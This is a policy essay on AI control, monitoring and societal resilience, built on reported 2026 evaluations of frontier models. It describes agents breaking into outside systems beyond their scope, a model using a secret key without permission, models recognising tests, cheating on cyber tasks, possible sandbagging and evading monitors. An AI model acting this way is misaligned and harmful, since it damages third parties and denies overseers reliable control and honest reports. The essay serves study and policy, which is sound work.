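# Control and societal resilience measures when AI alignment lags capabilities

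## Why the gap between AI capability and control is a policy problem

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing software and operating other programs. A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable systems and release better versions every few months. They have been slower to learn how to make these systems do what people intend, and how to stop them when they do something else. While this lag lasts, the policy questions are which systems to train or release, what limits to place on them, and how to prepare for harm that those limits fail to prevent.

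Part of the lag comes from how developers build AI systems. They train a model, the part of the system that does the computing, by adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than programming its behaviour step by step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the measure may be a poor stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Second, the model may generalise wrongly from good examples. Researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the system passed it and went to the old spot. Developers can correct such faults once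 they see them, but they cannot test in advance every situation in which people will use a system.

### An agent in the accounts department

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools to act towards a goal with limited human direction. Suppose a plumbing parts wholesaler gives one access to its computers, where it can read and send email, change entries in the accounts and issue refunds. A manager tells it to reduce the total of unpaid invoices.

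*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. If an agent is told to reduce the total of a company's unpaid invoices, an aligned agent writes to the customers who owe money, while a misaligned one might cancel the invoices, which lowers the total faster and literally satisfies the instruction.

*Control* means measures that limit what an AI system can do, or stop it, whether or not it is aligned. The wholesaler can withhold permission to cancel invoices, cap refunds and keep a way to cut off the agent's access immediately. The cap works the same however well the developer trained the model, so control matters most while nobody can be sure of alignment.

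*Monitoring* means observing a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning, actions or surroundings to detect harmful behaviour. Here it might be a log of every change to the accounts and an alert when forty invoices disappear within an hour. Monitoring stops nothing unless somebody reads the alert and can act on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes monitoring in its definition of control, but warns that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. Distinguishing monitoring from control is useful because a company can easily have a good log of what a system does but no way to shut it down.

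*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, a dismissed clerk whose password still works might tell an AI agent to send him the customers' bank details. If the agent sends them, it has done what its user intended, so making it more obedient to users would not have prevented the harm.

*Loss of control*, which is far more serious, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The cancelled invoices do not qualify, since the manager can switch the agent off and restore the accounts. Loss of control would begin if copies of the agent were running on machines that neither the wholesaler nor the developer could find or shut down. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system is capable of undermining human control, it tends to use that capability, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity.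 The opportunity depends on how critical the connected systems are, what the AI system can reach and what it has permission to do. The wholesaler has no say over how the developer trained the model, but it decides nearly everything about access and permissions.

Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked those capabilities, though they drew on evidence published before December 2025, which is old for this field. The case for policy does not depend on who is right, because harms like the cancelled invoices and the stolen bank details require only an agent with ordinary office permissions.

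*Societal resilience* is society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from AI. In the example, much of this capacity lies outside the wholesaler. The customers' banks resist the theft by demanding a second proof of identity before money moves. Suppliers absorb the disruption by shipping from paper orders while the accounts are down. Backups kept off the network make recovery possible. A regulator that hears of the case can warn other firms to remove the same permission.

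Combining these measures is an example of *defence in depth*, the use of several safeguards so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. Each safeguard in the example has some weakness, and the combination works only to the extent that the safeguards do not share the same weaknesses. If the wholesaler replaces the clerk who approves refunds with a second AI system, both systems may have the same fault. Bengio and colleagues report that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities. The problem also affects AI developers, who according to Casper and Mindermann increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight.

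### How a company's problem becomes a public one

When a bad agent leaks bank details, some of the cost falls on customers, who had no part in choosing the agent. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a typical market failure: a company that does not pay for the harm its product does to others has too little reason to prevent it. If the wholesaler and the developer bore the whole cost, governments could mostly leave them to weigh it against the cost of safeguards. Courts can shift some of the cost back to them, but it is unclear how well this will work with AI, because responsibility spreads across the developer of the model, the firm that built the agent on top of it, the company that deployed it and the person who used it. Tracing a harm to a design choice also takes information that developers keep to themselves. Since a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and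 education, one fault can surface in all of these sectors at once.

Competition discourages developers and governments from taking precautions alone. A developer that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Governments that regard AI as a strategic industry face a similar choice if they expect other countries not to take comparable precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well these work in the long run. A rule that binds every competitor removes the competitive disadvantage of caution, but no single developer can impose one.

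Some decisions also cannot be reversed, such as releasing an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such models are useful, especially to researchers and to organisations that cannot afford to train their own. A hosting site can take down its copy after release, but others remain on private machines, where users can remove the safeguards, ignore the developer's corrections and work without monitoring. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the capability. If that is right, a frontier developer that restricts access to a dangerous capability gives the rest of society only months to prepare.

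A common test for releasing a new open-weight model is how much it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of small additions, each acceptable on this test, can add up to a large increase. Theft of a model's weights would have much the same effect as their release, although as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case.

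Governments have to make decisions about AI before they have conclusive evidence, because AI capabilities change quickly and evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*.

The evidence arrives slowly, partly because pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test. Developers also know what went wrong during training, while outsiders mostly do not. Meanwhile, the best systems improve from month to month, and a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Rules written early can also miss later developments. Some governments decide which models face stricter requirements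 by training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Developers then found that they could also improve a model's performance by using more computation each time somebody uses it, which a training threshold does not count.

The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, whereas for risks from future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. One of the two possible mistakes is also easier to undo. A legislature can amend a badly drawn threshold, though doing so has drawbacks, but nobody can reverse the release of open weights. That is a reason to ask for stronger evidence of safety before such a release than before a step the developer can reverse.

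### From Bletchley to Singapore

Governments first addressed these risks together in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Their declaration said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. They also asked for a shared evidence base, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, but the second edition says that safeguards and company procedures will probably fail to prevent some incidents, and it includes a section on what society can do about them.

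The Singapore Consensus grew out of a different process. Singapore brought together researchers, developers and officials in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the second meeting, among them employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. The first edition divided the field into three areas. The edition of July 2026 has four:

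- risk assessment, which estimates how severe and how likely a harm is, and so informs decisions about development and release;
- development, which covers specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying the result;
- control, which covers monitoring a system after its developer has built it, and intervening;
- societal resilience, which covers watching how AI spreads and is used, hardening the systems that society depends on, and responding to incidents.

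Casper and Mindermann attribute the addition to the growth in misuse and malfunctions, which they say shows that "harm prevention efforts alone are insufficient". They cite cyberattacks, sexual abuse material, and new AI capabilities that raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Finding more vulnerabilities can also help defenders, who can repair them. Casper and Mindermann give no count or baseline for misuse as a whole, so their claim of steep growth is better support for their general argument than for any particular rate.

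They also observe that existing methods could have prevented many of the recent incidents, so lagging science does not explain all of them. In those cases, the developer or the company that deployed the system had a remedy and did not use it. More research alone will not fix this, so Casper and Mindermann call for stronger incentives and accountability. Agreement that resilience matters has also come well before proof that resilience measures work. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that these measures work against harm from AI, and took many of their examples from other kinds of disaster.

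### A frontier developer's own assessment

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the gap in stronger terms than either group of experts. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to responsibly continue scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Scaling means training AI systems with ever more computing power.

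Pachocki's reasons concern the methods developers now use. Rewarding good behaviour during training works well on average, but it depends on whether the training covered the kinds of situation the system later meets. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, they respected a limit on manipulating people but overstepped others. Developers also train models on material that encourages good conduct, but further training towards very hard goals can wear that effect away. For monitoring, OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki reports that the company's own evaluations show that this is becoming less reliable.

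He calls OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but he worries that alignment may not improve fast enough to keep ahead of capability.

Policymakers have reason to take Pachocki's view seriously because he sees results that outsiders do not and is asking for limits on his own industry. But it is one person's judgement, outsiders cannot check it, and "much longer" and "sufficient" are imprecise. His company was also still moving ahead. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday on the same day. According to Fortune (2026), the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person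 to step in at least once.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but in the same passage he doubts that greatly speeding up such research is the right collective choice. This suggests he thinks caution is worthwhile but that a company practising it alone would fall behind. The best argument he knows for continuing quickly is that defenders will need powerful and aligned AI to secure infrastructure against other AI. He asks for voluntary slowdowns until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could then enforce.

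Pachocki expects the line between misuse and misaligned action to blur, because a very capable agent trained to do harm is likely to go beyond what the person who trained it intended. A bank or hospital under attack may then be unable to tell whether a person is directing the agent, but it will need the same backups and emergency contacts in either case.

Those who must act while control lags behind AI capability have to judge how large the gap is, decide whether to train or release a system, restrict and monitor it in use, respond when it breaks its limits, and prepare society for the harm that gets through. How to divide money and people among these tasks is disputed. The tasks are listed in logical order, but preparation should start early because it takes the longest. Passing laws and securing the supply chains for AI hardware both take years, so a government that starts preparing only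 after the first serious failure may still be drafting laws when the next one happens.

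## Judging how far control lags behind capability

To measure the gap, an assessor has to compare what a system can do with how well people can keep it within the limits they set. The two are measured in different units, and no formula converts one into the other. Capability tests yield hours of work, networks broken into or shares of a research programme. Control tests yield rates of misbehaviour in particular situations, and judgements about how much of a system's reasoning people can still follow.

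Even tests of the same tendency can rank models differently. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, reports that Sol attacked computers outside its assignment in 55.4 per cent of runs of one test, and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the same tendency in a different situation and found that Astra attacked outside targets in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Averaging the two results would hide that the ranking depends on the situation.

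Rates also leave out how much people use a system and how much damage one violation can do. If a developer halves the rate of serious violations while customers give the system three times as much work, the number of violations rises by half. If the system has also learned to break into well-defended networks, each violation may do more damage. It is therefore better to keep the results separate and compare each with the previous model's result on the same test.

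### What the capability tests measure

The best-known measure of general capability is the *time horizon* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has a model attempt each task about eight times. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists the tasks, which are mostly software engineering, machine-learning research and small jobs on a computer. A twelve-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks of this kind that take a skilled person twelve hours, not to how long the model can run unattended.

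The choice of a 50 per cent success rate greatly affects the measured horizon. In a table from October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent but only about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is more useful to a manager deciding what to leave unreviewed, although it still allows one failure in five.

METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for the trend since 2023 and 89 days for the trend since 2024, so the estimate depends on the starting year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to growth in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which cannot continue at the same rate once it takes up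 a sizeable fraction of computing spending.

This measure has reached its ceiling because METR has too few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats results above 16 hours as unreliable. METR also has limited capacity and skips some models. When Metavert read METR's data on 6 October, it found no update after 8 May, so there was still no figure for Astra.

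One of AISI's two measures of a narrower capability, breaking into computer systems, is a set of 95 short tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

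The other method is a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model must break into over many steps. The range AISI used in the spring simulated a weakly defended company network, and GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed there. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol in none. The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

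Once a model succeeds on every attempt at a cyber range, the range can measure only how quickly and cheaply it does so. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Other tests are still hard enough to measure further gains in capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra left most of the company's medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the top level.

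The Zero Energy result could overstate or understate the threat to real organisations. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the public versions. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. However, AISI regards the result as a minimum, since a larger budget or human guidance could improve on it. Haigh also said that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

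AISI reports that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes the measured capability, so a score should be reported with the limit used. AISI has also found cheating in all its cyber capability tests. If a model cheats to get the answer, its score may overstate its skill at the assigned task, and the run is also evidence that the model does not follow the rules.

Anthropic has an index that comes closer to measuring the speed of AI development. In September 2026, the company reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index is far from its ceiling of 100 per cent, but it covers only one company, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It also does not measure whether the research got better.

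An older measure, the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, has little room left to rise. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the share had passed 80 per cent by May. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human review of the code has become the bottleneck. This matters for control because a company in this position must either accept slower work or check less of it.

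### Whether systems stay within their scope

The most direct evidence on the other side is how often a system goes beyond what its user authorised. Testers usually measure this with the system's outer safeguards switched off, so the results show how well aligned the system is but not whether control measures would have stopped the violations.

OpenAI ran several tests of this kind on Astra and Sol. In one, the model met a barrier while working, such as a message refusing it access, that it should have respected. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. In another test, OpenAI gave the models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Sol caused an unauthorised outcome, such as a purchase or a data leak, in 18.8 per cent of cases and Astra in 3.4 per cent. Adding a simple instruction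 to ask the user before certain actions helped Sol, the less aligned model, much more, reducing its rate to 8.0 per cent and Astra's to 3.0 per cent.

OpenAI also re-ran 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents, using simulated tool responses. A monitoring system looked for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged 34 by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one case, the task was to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret access key without permission and used it to read messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for such keys, but less often for most other kinds of action.

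The Hugging Face break-in prompted the test in which Astra scored zero. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier way to get the answer, which required attacking a machine outside the exercise. Sol's score of 55.4 per cent is for the highest reasoning setting, whereas OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48 per cent. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, though it does penalise cheating in training generally. It also acknowledges that a zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

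AISI's simulation, published on 28 September 2026, illustrates that limit. It concerned *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. AISI gave the models a difficult security challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated all the internet's responses, so no real system was within reach. AISI ran the test without the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that block such activity. Astra completed an attack on software outside the challenge in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

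The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks earlier, reports that in AISI's testing Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The first result is 12 per cent, well below the later 29.2 per cent, and an assessor should not combine the two without knowing whether AISI counted the same thing both times. Given the drop from 60 to 2, anyone who deploys an agent should state the boundary explicitly, but they should not rely on that alone, because Astra still went out of scope in 2 samples.

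Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement. Sometimes it went ahead on that basis, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A request for approval therefore protects an operator only if a person answers it.

AISI had already seen similar behaviour outside a simulation. In July 2026 it tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges with live internet access. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people and organisations, according to its technical paper as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm. OpenAI, whose Sol model took two of the actions, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Vague instructions therefore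 led to violations outside the simulation too, though 19 incidents across seven models are too few to give a reliable rate for any one model.

### Recognised tests and unreadable reasoning

AISI's main reservation about its simulation is that Astra may have realised it was in one. A system's recognition that it is being tested, called *evaluation awareness*, can distort the results. The system will look safer than it is if it behaves well only when it recognises a test, and more dangerous than it is if it attacks a target because it has correctly concluded that the target is fake.

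Testers mostly look for this awareness in the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found it in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.5 had shown it in 27.7 per cent of samples at the high setting. Given those rates and the three-day test period, Apollo did not regard Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

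In OpenAI's re-run of employees' coding tasks, the share showing test awareness was lower, at 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it noticed the test more often. But the check misses any awareness that the models didn't write down.

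A model's belief that nothing is real is not very reassuring. The system card notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their scope. A model that acts outside its scope in a simulation may therefore do so against a real company.

All of this depends on how much a system reveals in its written reasoning, and Astra reveals less than its predecessor. AISI found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside test on a wider set of tasks, gave only a rough range of 8 minutes to an hour because many of the tasks were too easy for Astra. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and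 reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra appears to have got there about three years early, though AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in the model’s training data.

Astra is also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning. When AISI told the models to follow some rule in their reasoning, Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples and Sol in 48 per cent. People can generally still understand Astra's reasoning, but it is more compressed and contains more phrases of unclear meaning. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when told to, and concluded that the company would probably not reliably catch a model that deliberately did badly in a test. This makes measurements of capability less reliable too, because a low score on a dangerous skill may mean only that the model was not trying.

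### How well aligned are current models?

Researchers who accept much of this evidence still disagree about what it implies. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* sets out several of their positions.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he expects current methods to be enough. He argues that models learn to understand human values from the vast amounts of human writing they train on, whereas researchers once feared they would have to build that understanding from scratch. He also thinks developers can recover from mistakes. New models are expensive, improve gradually during training and have so far followed a smooth trend, so he does not expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage before people can correct it.

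In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He finds current models better aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones. His estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can test. Even a 5 per cent chance of extinction would justify a great deal of precaution.

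Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, also considers current models fairly well aligned, but he thinks the hard problems are still to come. People can check most of what today's systems do. Once a system is more capable than its overseers, the overseers may not be able to tell good work from bad, and nobody has yet shown that present methods will still work then. Hubinger's colleague Jan Leike describes the present situation as alignment "on easy mode". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, reports that the basic methods of AI-assisted oversight have worked better than he expected, but he too expects much to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

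The dispute is about whether developers will keep noticing failures while they can still correct them. Events since then give some support to both sides. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test for that kind of failure, and the next model passed it. Garriga-Alonso relies on this cycle of error and correction. But within a month, AISI had found a closely related failure that was more common in the new model. AISI built its test from earlier incidents, and it says that finding kinds of failure no previous model has shown is an urgent and open problem. The decline in readable reasoning supports Hubinger's side more, because it makes failures harder to notice and therefore harder to correct.

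Part of the disagreement is about how much effort will go into safety, more than how hard alignment is. Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies will not achieve it without regulation. If they are right, good alignment results from one careful developer are not enough to predict how the industry as a whole will do.

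### A worked assessment of GPT-6 Astra

The table is a short assessment of Astra, filled in from its system card and outside tests. It lists each result with its conditions and gives each unanswered question its own row.

| Question | Result | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| How long a task can it complete half the time? | **Unknown** | METR had no figure by 6 October 2026 |
| Can it break into a hardened network? | Yes, in every completed run | AISI; safeguards off, no defenders |
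| Can it do so against an alert security team? | **Unknown** | AISI's range had no such team |
| How much AI research does it lead? | **Unknown** | Anthropic's index covers only Claude |
| Does it attack outside targets in hard hacking exercises? | 0% of runs | OpenAI; safeguards off |
| Does it attack outside software when internet access seems open? | 29.2% of runs | AISI, as reported by Help Net Security; simulation, classifiers off |
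| How often does it seriously overreach in coding work? | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks | OpenAI; simulation of employees' tasks |
| How often does it do so in public use, with safeguards on? | **Unknown** | OpenAI's simulation does not measure this directly |
| Does its reasoning mention being tested? | 9.6% of tasks; 41–51% of samples | OpenAI; Apollo Research |
| Does it recognise tests without writing so? | **Unknown** | Written reasoning cannot settle this |
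| How much can it do without written reasoning? | Mathematics problems of about 31 minutes | AISI; possibly inflated |
| How often does it avoid monitoring in ordinary use? | **Unknown** | OpenAI mostly tested this under instruction; AISI did not test it |

Astra is clearly better than Sol at breaking into networks, and its reasoning is harder to monitor. Whether it also keeps to its scope better than Sol depends on the work. For security work with internet access, an assessor should assume that the gap between capability and control has widened. For office work with fixed permissions, OpenAI's results suggest that Astra is less likely to overstep, but OpenAI is Astra's developer, and the model's reasoning is harder to monitor in this work too.

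Different organisations could fill the empty rows. METR would need time to test Astra and longer tasks to test it on. AISI could repeat its range test with people defending the range. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use in public deployment, so it is best placed to publish how often the model oversteps there. A government assessor could ask for that figure first. Test recognition that the model does not write down is the hardest to measure, because it would take a method that does not depend on what the model writes.

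## Deciding whether to train or release a system

Somebody has to decide which results of an assessment like the one of Astra are bad enough to stop a training run or hold back a release. It is better to decide this before the results come in, because a company with a finished product has a strong reason to find them acceptable. Many developers have therefore written rules for themselves. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 12 companies have a safety framework, a document that describes the tests a company plans to run and the safeguards it plans to add as its models improve. Most of these rules are voluntary.

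A developer that follows such a framework first sets a capability threshold and tests whether a model has reached it. The developer then states which safeguards the model needs and argues that they are adequate. Outsiders may check this argument before the developer proceeds, restricts the model or stops. Each model needs more than one decision, because training it, letting employees work with it and selling it create different risks.

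### Setting the threshold

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. It has "Critical" capability if it could introduce new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development.

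The thresholds apply to biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only the general goal. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave the company room for judgement.

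Tests seldom prove that a model is below a threshold, so developers have begun to add safeguards when they are unsure. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. This approach gives developers a reason to build better tests, since they must pay for the extra safeguards until they can rule the danger out. If they waited for proof of danger instead, weak tests would make it easier to release a model.

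Thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody thought to include. In 2025 OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards for further research, because they did not yet meet its criteria for a threshold. Yet agents that overstepped their limits were a main reason the company paused training in 2026. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company needed a broader approach than the framework.

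On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer whose model was about to pass the first threshold would have to show that it could reliably monitor the model.

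This would tie the safeguards to general capability, so nobody would have to foresee each danger. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes that developers' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Thresholds based on training compute largely miss those gains too. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

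### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A good case for using Astra as a coding assistant would not justify connecting it to the controls of a power station. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody must still decide what risk is acceptable. Anthropic, which published outlines of such cases in 2024, thought the conclusion should ideally be an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It considered a mathematical guarantee probably infeasible and expected that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

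On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for one stage of training, reinforcement learning, along with an ambition to work towards safety cases. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars: alignment, containment and monitoring. They can serve as the outline of a case for letting a training run continue. The main claim would be that the run poses no unacceptable risk to anyone outside the company, and three narrower claims would support it:

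- The model is unlikely to try anything harmful. The evidence would be that people and AI agents have checked the training data for tasks that reward cheating, that the scoring penalises attempts to exploit the test environment, and that the model recognises tests less often than a limit set in advance.
- If it tried, it could not get out. The evidence would come from letting recent versions of the model attack the *sandbox* (the closed environment in which it trains) and every service it can reach from there.
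- If it began to get out, someone would stop it. The evidence would be a live monitor that misses few harmful actions, an alert that reaches a person on duty and pauses the run automatically, and records that nobody can alter afterwards.

Events in 2026 weakened all three claims. OpenAI had kept some connections from its training environment to outside services for measurement, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI had agents attack these services, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one. Until OpenAI repaired them, those weaknesses would have invalidated the containment claim. METR and Redwood Research then reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*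 (2026), the review had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. That flaw would have invalidated the monitoring claim. The evidence for alignment is also weaker when a model often mentions being tested, as Astra did in Apollo Research's tests.

A case can also fail because its parts depend on the same evidence. A model's written reasoning helps to show both that the model isn't trying to cause harm and that a monitor would notice if it were, so if that reasoning is hard to follow, two of the case's three claims are weaker. OpenAI's guidelines aim to protect this evidence by hiding the reasoning from automated graders, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to write it regardless of how it acts. Evidence also goes out of date. A sandbox that contained last month's version of a model may not contain this month's,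 so the case for a long training run must be renewed as the run proceeds.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could become as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. The September guidelines also did not cover the use of models by employees and customers. By 18 November the company had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for the field to rethink how it constructs safety cases, which it borrowed from older safety-critical industries. A safety case that only its author has examined offers little protection, even if it closely follows aviation practice.

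### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

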